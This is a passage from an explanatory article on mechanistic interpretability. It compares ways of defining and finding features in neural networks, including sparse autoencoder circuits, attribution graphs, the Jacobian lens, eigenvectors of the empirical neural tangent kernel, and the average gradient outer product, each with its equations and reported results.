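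$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha (v^\alpha)^\top$$

In each mode, $v^\alpha$ places the items along a dimension, $u^\alpha$ lists the properties that go with that dimension, and $s_\alpha$ is its strength. One mode separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Starting from small random weights, the network learns each mode separately, along an S-shaped curve, in a time of about

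$$t_\alpha = \frac{\tau}{s_\alpha} \ln\frac{s_\alpha}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the mode's small starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. It therefore learns to tell animals from plants before it learns to tell birds from fish.

In this theory, a statement like "the network is now learning the animal–plant feature" has an exact meaning. But the feature comes from $\Sigma^{yx}$, which one can compute without training a network. The theory also doesn't determine where in the hidden layer the feature is. Saxe and colleagues show that the hidden representation is fixed only up to an arbitrary rotation, so two networks can learn the same modes along different directions.

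The modes may not be unique. If each of the four items has exactly one property of its own, the bird–fish and flower–tree modes are equally strong. The decomposition could then return mixtures of the two instead, such as a mode that sets canary and oak against salmon and rose. These mixtures are mathematically as valid as the modes that people find natural.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extend this approach to several kinds of two-layer network that start from very small weights. In such networks the loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. According to their account, each neuron that is still inactive turns, during the flat periods, towards the direction that maximises its utility,

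$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\big]$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's output and $r(x)$ is the part of the correct answer that the active neurons still get wrong. The first neuron to grow large enough becomes active and the loss drops as all the active neurons adjust. The process then repeats with what is left of the error.

What a neuron learns at each drop depends on the setting. Kunin and colleagues derive singular modes for linear networks, principal components for a simple linear transformer, and Fourier features for modular addition. They say that mechanistic interpretability lacks a theoretical framework that formally defines features and predicts when they will emerge. Their framework does both for tasks that people can write as equations. Applying it to a language model would require computing the utility over the whole distribution of text, and someone would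 still have to decide which properties of the resulting directions to call features.

Theories of SAE training also rely on a list of features, but more explicitly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover features. The proof splits each gradient step into the contribution of one feature and that of all the others, which is possible because the paper's model of the data includes a matrix with every true feature as a known vector.

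### Sparse feature circuits

For a real language model, researchers have no such matrix and usually take the list from a trained dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then wrote each activation as

$$a = \sum_j z_j d_j + b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Keeping $\varepsilon$ makes the equation exact, so the latents and the error terms together can stand in for the model's own activations.

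To find which latents matter, Marks and colleagues compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". They estimated each latent's effect by multiplying the change in its strength between the two inputs by $g \cdot d_j$. A more accurate version averages the gradient at ten points between the inputs. They kept the latents with the largest effects, estimated the connections between them in a similar way, and called the result a circuit. To score a circuit's faithfulness, they replaced everything outside it with average values and measured how much of the model's preference remained. A score of 1 means all of it remained.

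Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's behaviour. The error terms contained only 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. If the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 1), the best reconstruction of (3, 2) is (2.5, 2.5), and the error is (0.5, −0.5). The error has under 4% of the activation's squared length but contributes all of the score.

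The circuits that people read are also less complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left, few enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit made sense, but its faithfulness was 0.21. Some latents detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of a phrase or clause modifying the subject, and others promoted the matching verb form.

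The latents were still useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession, then switched off the latents that a person judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched gender fell from 87% to 54%. This is evidence that the latents can help someone correct a network, but it doesn't show that the network computes with them.

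Marks and colleagues also reported that it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the behaviour, which seemed a strong argument for dictionaries. Arora and colleagues traced much of the gap to the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves, just after the nonlinear function, made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Computing gradients differently, by treating each nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier, closed the remaining gap with SAEs. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on the same kind of grammar task.

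Neurons reconstruct an MLP layer's activation exactly, so this choice leaves no error term. However, it omits the residual stream and the attention layers, whose axes are less natural units. The lack of an error term is also not evidence that the neurons are the right features, because any complete set of directions can give an exact sum, as the two lists for (3, 2) showed.

### Attribution graphs

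Anthropic's attribution graphs apply the same idea to single prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a dictionary whose latents each read from the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder approximates the computation from a layer's input to its output. The graph's nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the possible next tokens and the reconstruction errors.

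Ameisen and colleagues compute the weight of each connection by multiplying the earlier latent's write direction by the Jacobian between the two layers and then by the later latent's read direction, and scaling the result by the earlier latent's strength. To keep these effects linear, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their values on the prompt and trace all effects through the dictionary instead of the original MLP layers. The weights of all connections into a latent add up to the input that determines whether it fires.

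Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the corresponding graph for SAEs as a product of matrices:

$$\text{graph} = E\,J\,D$$

The matrix $D$ contains the earlier SAE's directions, $J$ is the Jacobian of the layers in between, and $E$ is the later SAE's encoder. $J$ comes from the model, but $D$ and $E$ come from training the SAEs, so different SAEs give a different graph. Some researchers choose SAEs partly for the graph they produce. For example, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains pairs of SAEs to have few connections between them.

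Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of the same prompts made with a cross-layer transcoder and with separate transcoders for each layer. On a question about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer dictionary merged into latents at the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it is wrong about how the model works if the model really does reinforce these concepts step by step.

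It is also unclear which type of dictionary reconstructs best. Shi and colleagues point out that one comparison found per-layer transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 and two Pythia models, while another found them worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening on the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off in the original model. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the graph's model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over later layers.

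They also describe what the graphs leave out:

- **Reconstruction errors:** error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. When a user hid a request for malware in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.
- **Attention:** asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but not to the date 1945, because the model had picked out the right option through its attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added explanations of these patterns to the graphs.
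- **Inactive latents:** a latent for "can't answer" may matter because something has suppressed it, but the graph normally shows only active latents.
- **The level of detail:** twelve different prompts led Claude 3.5 Haiku to say "during", yet no latent was active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues often group such latents by hand, which adds another human choice to the list.

### How much of a graph survives a new seed

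To measure how much the graph depends on the dictionary, Li trained SAEs with six different seeds on two layers of Pythia-70M. The model and its Jacobians stayed the same, so any difference between the graphs came from the SAEs. He then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another's, scoring the result on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than an empty graph. The score was 0.22 when he paired each latent with at most one latent from the other seed, and 0.57 when he wrote each latent as a combination of several.

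Much of the graph is therefore shared between seeds but divided into different pieces. The score was higher, 0.85, for the part of the graph that involves only the first seed's active latents. But researchers normally keep only the active latents of the dictionary they use, and when Li did this for the second seed too, the score fell to 0.47. Most of the loss came from latents that narrowly missed the threshold for being active. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the threshold recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%.

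The threshold also causes problems within a single dictionary. The SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, so when an intervention lifts one latent into this group, its strength jumps from zero and another latent drops out. A gradient calculated beforehand misses both changes. In five public pairs of SAEs, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer 74 to 89% of the time. For one of these pairs, the usual graph's predictions of the latents' strengths had a median error of 74% of the true change. When Li used the gradient to update every latent's score and then reselected the strongest, the error fell to 12%.

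However, the corrected graph predicted the model's behaviour less well, even though it predicted the latents better. On a grammar task, Li inserted each graph's predicted latent strengths into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference between verb forms with the true change. The average error was 0.285 for the corrected graph, 0.146 for the usual one, and 0.237 for predicting no change. When latents switch on or off, the reconstruction jumps but the model's activation doesn't. In the real model, a change in the error term cancels the jump, but Li's test held that term fixed.

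### The vocabulary as a dictionary

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that needs no trained dictionary, the Jacobian lens. It takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, as Katz and colleagues had done for training gradients. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts with the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at layer $l$. It averages this matrix over a thousand prompts, over positions $t$ in the text and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

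$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $J_l$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction per token. On average across contexts, an activation that points along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" now or later. An older method, the logit lens, skips $J_l$ and treats every layer as if it were the last.

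*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared among the top words only after layer 26 of 34. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24. Anthropic's researchers also swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6. Anthropic published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues with its paper, and these include a replication of some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

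A fixed list of words removes the dependence on a training seed and gives every direction a name. But the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activation can still be written as many different sums of token directions. Anthropic's researchers therefore require the sum to be sparse, which is the same kind of assumption behind SAEs. The sum usually has at most 25 tokens with positive strengths, and the researchers describe the exact limit as somewhat arbitrary.

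Sparse sums of this kind accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but they seem to strongly affect what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a part made of token directions, which held 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the first part with that of another item, the new item moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 5%.

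Still, the remainder contains information that the model uses in other ways. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The model must have represented the language somewhere else too, and an analyst who relied on the lens would have missed the representation that controlled the writing.

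The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token, such as "prompt injection", and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Its output is a list of separate words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may appear without showing how they are related. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the lens will be useful in limited ways, such as suggesting explanations for odd behaviour during an audit.

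A list of words can miss information such as the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores along a curve. Anthropic's researchers found that when a model is only deciding where to break a line, the line's length affects its output but doesn't appear in the lens. When they told the model to count the characters silently, "forty" appeared in the lens for a line of 40 characters.

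## The gradient kernel, from modular addition to a language model

Comparing the weight gradients of two inputs doesn't require a list of features, unlike dividing a gradient into shares. Lin uses such comparisons to find features, and has tested the method on networks that researchers know progressively less about in advance. The February 2026 version of Lin's paper covers a toy model with planted features and two networks that do modular addition. The May 2026 version covers modular addition and Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google.

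### From one training step to a kernel

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, and let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of derivatives of that output with respect to every weight. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs, the dot product of their two lists:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla f(x')$$

"Empirical" means that the derivatives come from a trained network rather than an idealised one. An entry is large and positive if the same small changes to the weights would raise the output for both inputs.

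The table appears as soon as one asks what a single training step does. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the derivation in three lines. Suppose the training examples $x_\alpha$ have targets $y_\alpha$ and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. One step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_\alpha \big(y_\alpha - f(x_\alpha)\big)\, \nabla f(x_\alpha)$$

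A small change $\Delta w$ alters the output for any input $x$ by about $\nabla f(x) \cdot \Delta w$, so

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta \sum_\alpha K(x, x_\alpha)\,\big(y_\alpha - f(x_\alpha)\big)$$

The kernel therefore determines how much an error on one example changes the output for another.

The red and blue eggs and cubes give a kernel small enough to write out. Let the network compute $f = w_1 c + w_2 s$, where $c$ is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and $s$ is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. The derivatives with respect to the two weights are $c$ and $s$, so $K = cc' + ss'$:

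| | Red cube | Red egg | Blue cube | Blue egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red egg | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue egg | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the output for a red cube is too low by 1, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ raises that output by 0.2, lowers the output for a blue egg by 0.2, and does not change the other two.

When a network has many outputs, such as one for each possible answer, its gradient kernel has an entry for every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs. Lin gets a single table by averaging over the outputs or, in the toy model, by stacking the entries into one larger table.

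The dot product is a sum over weights, so one can also restrict it to the weights of one layer. This gives the layerwise eNTK, and adding up the layerwise kernels gives the full one. Since the gradient for a weight matrix is the incoming activation $a$ times the backward signal $g$, the layerwise kernel for a matrix that the network applies once per input is

$$K_l(x, x') = (a \cdot a')\,(g \cdot g')$$

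*Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the two parts the forward and backward kernels. Two inputs count as similar at a layer if they produce similar activations there and the output depends on the layer in similar ways for both.

### Why the leading eigenvectors are candidates

For $N$ inputs, the kernel $K$ is an $N \times N$ matrix. An eigenvector is a list $v$ of $N$ numbers that $K$ only rescales, so $Kv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Like a feature, $v$ assigns one number to each input, so a researcher can compare it with a known feature by listing that feature's value on the same inputs. An SAE's dictionary entry is instead a direction in activation space.

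In the table above, the lists of colours $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and shapes $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ are both eigenvectors with eigenvalue 4. The list for the invented variable $q = c \times s$, $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The kernel thus separates colour and shape from $q$, which a causal test with an unrestricted map could not do.

If the kernel stays fixed during training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, so the network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. The leading eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel are the output patterns that small changes to its weights can produce most easily. Lin conjectures that these patterns match the features the network has learned.

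There are usually far fewer leading eigenvectors than inputs. *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) computed kernels for image classifiers and found that 32 directions explained 95% of the variance for the class "tench" (a fish). That is few enough to inspect, but it doesn't show that each direction is a feature.

Some leading eigenvectors are also patterns that nobody wanted the network to learn. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied photographs in which 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water. In a small image network, the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues focused on the background instead of the bird. If the network relies on the background, these eigenvectors describe the network correctly, even though they describe waterbirds poorly. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell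 Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, found that some kernel eigenvectors of image networks matched human expectations, while others predicted the label but failed after small, deliberate changes to the image. Anyone inspecting the eigenvectors should therefore expect not to recognize some of them.

### Outside the proven regime

The theory is exact only if the kernel stays fixed. *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid* (2023) describes when this is nearly true: the network's outputs have to be so sensitive to its weights that training can fit the data while barely moving them. Researchers call this lazy training, and very wide networks with suitable starting weights approach it. The function that a network learns then has a closed formula:

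$$f(x) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} K(x, x_\alpha)\, (K^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\, y_\beta$$

But a lazy network has no learned features to find. The *Pre-Strings Lectures* point out that its hidden layers stay close to their random starting values.

Lin's networks are not lazy, because their kernels change during training, and the transformer trains on a different loss from the one in the formula. Lin therefore relies on a conjecture, the empirical NTK hypothesis, that the formula can still approximate the learned function if it uses the kernel from the end of training. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) explains why this cannot hold in general. The trained function contains contributions from the kernel at every moment of training, and the final kernel may be unable to express some of them. In practice, though, the formula with the final kernel often models a network's predictions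 well.

Lin treats the theory only as motivation, so the support for the method comes from experiments. *Feature Learning Dynamics Under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task* is one precedent. It studies a task in which the correct answer depends on only a few of the inputs. While the network was still memorising, the kernel's eigenfunctions did not align with those inputs. The leading eigenfunctions shifted towards them at about the time the network began to generalise.

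### Fifty planted features

Lin's first test uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 50 features. Each feature is 0.8 times as important as the one before, so an error on the last counts tens of thousands of times less than an error on the first. Lin computed the kernel, sorted its eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and looked for sudden drops, or cliffs, and found two. The number of eigenvalues before the first cliff matched the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the number before the second matched the total number of features in the data.

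The eigenvectors matched the planted features only after Lin rescaled the derivatives. The toy model's loss weights each feature's error by the feature's importance $I_i$, but the kernel formula weights all errors equally. Lin therefore multiplied the derivatives belonging to feature $i$ by $I_i^{\beta/2}$ and tried several values of $\beta$. All 50 features became visible near $\beta = 0.3$.

Two things limit what this result can show about a network whose features are unknown. First, the weighted loss would suggest $\beta = 1$ rather than 0.3, since weighting a squared error by $I_i$ is the same as multiplying the output by $\sqrt{I_i}$. Second, 0.3 stands out because we know the 50 features and can see that they all appear at that value, which we can't check in a language model.

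The eigenvectors between the earlier cliff and the cliff at 50 may represent properties of the data that the network has dropped. A weight's gradient includes the input that the weight multiplies, so a property of the data can enter the kernel even if the network does not store it.

### Two groups of 56

The modular-addition test starts with a network that adds modulo 29. It has no attention layers, and its 512 hidden neurons square their inputs. The features are sines and cosines, as in the networks described earlier, but this network uses all 14 distinct frequencies. A Fourier family, such as the sines and cosines of $a$, therefore has 28 members.

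Lin found two sharp drops in the kernel's eigenvalues, each at the end of a group of 56 eigenvectors, enough for two families. To identify the families, Lin summed the squared dot products between the eigenvectors in a group and the members of a family. A sum of 28 would mean the group contains the whole family, while random vectors give about 1.8.

The group with the larger eigenvalues scored 27.54 for the family of $a$, one of the two inputs, and also contained the family of $b$. The other group scored 26.53 for the family of $a+b$, and its remaining half corresponded to $a-b$. Each group scored below 0.3 for the other's families. The kernel recovered nearly all the right features and placed them in the right two groups without any information about trigonometry.

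However, the group for $a$ and $b$ was already there before training. Lin traces it to the form of the first layer's kernel and the symmetry of the task, which guarantee it whatever the network learns. It is evidence that the method can detect Fourier structure, but not that the network learned any. The group for sums and differences is better evidence of learning, because its cliff was absent at the start and appeared after about 90 passes through the training data, when the network suddenly began to answer unseen sums correctly. Lin saw the same pattern with moduli of 19, 23 and 31.

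The eigenvectors changed more gradually than the eigenvalues. They began to align with the sum and difference features well before the jump in accuracy and continued afterwards. The May version reports that the alignment increased fastest around the time the network began to generalise.

### Equal eigenvalues fix only a subspace

A high score for a whole group doesn't mean that each eigenvector is a single feature. Most eigenvectors in Lin's groups were mixtures, because their eigenvalues were almost exactly equal. If $Kv_1 = \lambda v_1$ and $Kv_2 = \lambda v_2$, then any combination of the two also satisfies the equation:

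$$K(\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2) = \lambda(\cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, v_2)$$

The kernel then determines the plane that contains $v_1$ and $v_2$ but not which two directions in it to use, as with the equally strong modes in the theory of Saxe and colleagues. In the example with four objects, colour and shape both have eigenvalue 4, so their sum is an equally valid eigenvector. It is positive for red cubes, negative for blue eggs and zero for the rest. A numerical solver could return colour and shape, or this sum and the corresponding difference.

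If the colour coordinate were ±2 instead of ±1, its eigenvalue would rise to 16 while shape's stayed at 4, and the computer would have to return colour and shape. It could separate the two features because they differ in strength, not because of what they mean.

In modular addition, the tie comes from a symmetry. Adding the same amount to every $a$ shifts all the waves but leaves the set of sums unchanged, so nothing favours a sine over a cosine or any other shifted wave. Lin separated the mixtures by using the order of the numbers. For the group containing the $a$ and $b$ families, the procedure was:

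1. Score each direction by how much its value changes when $a$ increases by 1, using the sum of squared differences over all pairs.
2. Rotate the group so that its directions run from the smoothest to the least smooth along $a$. Features of $b$ come first, because they don't change with $a$ at all, and low frequencies of $a$ come before high ones.
3. Take the half that is smoothest along $a$ and sort it by smoothness along $b$ in the same way.

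The rotated directions matched individual Fourier features one to one. For sums and differences, Lin measured smoothness along the diagonals instead. Increasing $a$ and $b$ by 1 each leaves $a-b$ unchanged but raises $a+b$ by 2. The diagonal measure worked less well because the highest frequency, 14, goes through almost a full cycle in each such step and so looks nearly as smooth as the lowest. Some sum features therefore stayed mixed with difference features.

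The rotation depends on a lot of prior knowledge. Lin had to know that the symbols stand for numbers on a cycle. Lin also used the scores against the Fourier families to decide whether to sort a group along the inputs or along the diagonals. Without this knowledge, a researcher would have two 56-dimensional subspaces and no reason to prefer any particular set of axes within either.

### A transformer, layer by layer

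Lin's second modular-addition network is a one-layer transformer. It uses only a few frequencies, and the seed determines which ones. In the run Lin examines most closely, they were 1 and 12. The layers' kernels differed in size by orders of magnitude, so the full kernel mostly reflected the largest of them, and Lin used the layerwise kernels instead.

Two frequencies give four features of each kind, a sine and a cosine per frequency. In the attention layer and in both matrices of the MLP layer, the five leading eigenvectors contained almost all of the combined features of the two inputs, such as $\cos(w_k a) + \cos(w_k b)$, with scores of 3.86 to 3.90 out of 4. In the output weights, the five leading eigenvectors scored 3.97 for features of the sum $a+b$. Random vectors scored about 0.15. The network computes the features in the same order, first those of the inputs and then those of the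 sum.

Lin's formulas show that the backward part of the layerwise kernel is the same for every input at the last two matrices, so the kernel there is a table of dot products between activations. Its eigenvectors are the patterns that PCA would find in those activations without first subtracting their average. The results for these matrices therefore support PCA as much as they support the gradient kernel. The backward part adds information only in the earlier matrices, where it reflects which neurons an input switches on.

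Four more runs with different seeds showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading eigenvectors at each matrix captured between 55% and 99% of the expected features. The lowest figure came from a run that had reached only 67% accuracy on unseen sums, so its features may still have been forming. In two of the four runs, the next group of eigenvectors at the MLP layer's output matrix captured less than half of the sum features.

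The eigenvalues in these runs also generally lacked a sharp cliff, and without one they don't indicate how many eigenvectors to keep. Lin based the number on how many frequencies each network used, which a Fourier analysis of its input weights had shown. A researcher without that analysis would have had to guess the number.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that Lin co-wrote, calls the eNTK work a hypothesis for identifying features. It says that gaps between eigenvalues probably reflect only part of the hierarchy of features in the data.

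### Fourteen grammar labels in Gemma

For Gemma-3-270M, Lin used grammar labels in place of a list of known features. The data were 1,024 short windows of text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An automatic tagger labelled the word that followed each window. For example, one window ends with "a pear fell from the", and the next word, "tree", is a noun. Eight of the 14 labels were for parts of speech, and six were for properties such as past tense and plural number.

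Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors of the eNTK at each of the model's 18 layers, 450 in all, using the Lanczos algorithm, which approximates leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel. For each label, Lin found the direction that best separated windows with the label from the rest, measured by AUC. The baseline was PCA on the model's activations, with the same number of directions.

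The eNTK lost to PCA on only one of the 14 labels. Lin then repeated the test on three more random draws of text. In one of these, infinitives were too rare to include, which leaves 41 comparisons. The eNTK won 36 of them, by an average of about 0.03 over all 41. Each cell below gives the eNTK's AUC followed by PCA's:

| Label of the next word | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.969, 0.930 | 0.966, 0.905 | 0.959, 0.896 |
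| Pronoun | 0.862, 0.776 | 0.796, 0.741 | 0.821, 0.785 |
| Past tense | 0.980, 0.960 | 0.987, 0.965 | 0.973, 0.947 |
| Plural | 0.819, 0.781 | 0.848, 0.758 | 0.820, 0.839 |
| Third person | 0.798, 0.762 | 0.759, 0.784 | 0.826, 0.821 |
| Conjunction | 0.841, 0.835 | 0.831, 0.849 | 0.852, 0.830 |
| Punctuation | 0.890, 0.890 | 0.852, 0.861 | 0.843, 0.859 |

Choosing the best of 450 directions raises the scores of both methods. For a label that applies to only 30 of the 1,024 windows, the best of 450 random rankings would typically have an AUC of about 0.67. The eNTK's lowest score in the repeated tests was 0.76, which chance alone is unlikely to explain. PCA had as many directions to choose from, and the eNTK's advantage over it is small but fairly consistent.

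Part of the eNTK's advantage over PCA may come from the choice of labels. The labels describe the next word, which is what the model predicts, and the eNTK uses gradients of the model's output while PCA on activations does not. In the repeated tests, the best eNTK direction always came from a late layer (11 to 17), where one would expect information about the next word. Labels for something earlier in the story, such as who is speaking, might favour the eNTK less. The comparison also doesn't show how the method would do against SAEs, or how much of its score it would keep on a model with random weights.

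### Grammar as a stand-in for features

The grammar labels are weaker evidence than the Fourier features, because researchers had worked out how the networks compute modular addition before Lin applied the kernel. In Gemma, a high AUC shows only that an eigenvector sorts the windows roughly as the tagger does, not that the model computes with a variable for "noun".

Like a probe, a direction can also match a label because of something else in the text. In a children's story, the word after "the" is usually a noun, so a direction that merely responds to "the" would score well on the noun label. In one of Lin's lists of examples, nearly all the windows end in "the" or "her" and are followed by a noun. Comparing only windows that end in the same word would help show whether a direction responds to the coming noun or to the word before it. A correct feature could also score badly, because the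 model may group words differently from the tagger.

An intervention could test whether the model uses these directions, but Lin does not report one. What to intervene on is also less obvious, because an eigenvector is a list of values for inputs, not a direction in the activations. One could move the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ along $\sum_i v_i \nabla f(x_i)$. By the definition of the kernel, this changes the outputs by $\epsilon\lambda v$, so it would have an effect for every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, whether or not the network uses the corresponding feature. A better test would be to find where the pattern occurs in the activations, remove it, and check whether the model loses the particular ability that the feature is supposed to support.

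Lin also mentions 2022 work in which Malladi and colleagues used the kernel of a trained language model to predict how well further training on new tasks would go. This suggests that the kernel contains information useful for learning, though it doesn't identify individual features either.

### Where the method needs a list of features

Computing the eigenvectors requires no list of features, only a trained network, a set of inputs and a choice of outputs. The result depends on all three. Different inputs give a different table, and so can different weights that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes $f = u_1 v_1 c + u_2 v_2 s$, where $c$ is colour, $s$ is shape and all four weights equal 1. The kernel is then $2cc' + 2ss'$, and colour and shape are tied. Changing $u_1$ to 2 and $v_1$ to 0.5 leaves every output the same, but the kernel becomes $4.25cc' + 2ss'$, and colour now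 comes first.

Choosing single directions within a subspace did require knowledge of the features. In modular addition, Lin used the Fourier families to decide how to rotate each group, and in the transformer, Lin used the known frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to keep. In Gemma, Lin used the labels to pick the best of the 450 directions. A researcher without labels would not know which of the 450 to take seriously, or whether to combine some of them first.

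Checking or naming a direction also depends on a list of candidate features. The Fourier features and the grammar labels served as these lists, and a feature on neither list would go unrecognised. Kunin and colleagues make a related point about kernel theory, which defines feature learning as a change in the kernel during training. They consider this definition mathematically precise but hard to interpret.

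Lin has tried to name directions without labels, in the modular-addition network that has no attention. An eigenvector can assign a value to a new input $x$ through the kernel:

$$s(x) = \sum_i v_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

Lin used gradient ascent, starting with random numbers as the input and adjusting them step by step to raise this value. When the direction corresponded to a wave of frequency $k$ in $b$, the resulting input had $k$ peaks across the positions for $b$ and little structure elsewhere. Someone who didn't know the Fourier solution could have guessed from this pattern that the direction stood for a wave.

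But that person would first have needed the right direction. Lin's directions came from the rotation, which relied on the Fourier families. Gradient ascent on an arbitrary mixture from the same group would probably produce a mixture of waves that is much harder to read. The pictures also make sense only because the input positions have a natural order from 0 to 28. The words in a language model's vocabulary have no such order, and nobody can read an input made of fractions of many words. Searching real text for the windows with the highest values avoids this problem, but a person or another model then has to say what the windows have in common, as with the latents of an SAE.

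## Deriving features from gradients and weights

Lin's kernel compares inputs. Researchers have also used gradients to compare directions inside a layer, and more recently they have split up the weights. Each of these methods starts from an assumption about what features are like rather than from a list of features.

### Ranking directions by their effect on the output

Let $J_l(x)$ be the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to the activation that enters layer $l$ on input $x$. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) over $n$ inputs is

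$$G_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_l(x_i)^\top J_l(x_i)$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top G_l\,u$ is the average squared rate at which the outputs change as the activation moves along $u$. The eigenvectors of $G_l$ are perpendicular, and their eigenvalues rank them by their effect on the outputs.

The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) connects this matrix to the layer's trained weights $W_l$:

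$$W_l^\top W_l \propto G_l^{\,\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a power between 0 and 1, often 1/2. The left side measures how strongly the weights respond to each direction. According to the ansatz, a trained layer responds most to the directions that affect the output most. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) states the ansatz for each layer, treating the rest of the network as a smaller network whose input is that layer's activations.

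The evidence for the Neural Feature Ansatz is fairly strong for first layers. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between its two sides on various classification tasks, with a closer match when networks are thought to learn features, such as when starting weights are near zero. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and that it depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure. The explanation is less settled. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a rival, the Features at Convergence Theorem, which was proposed as a first-principles alternative.

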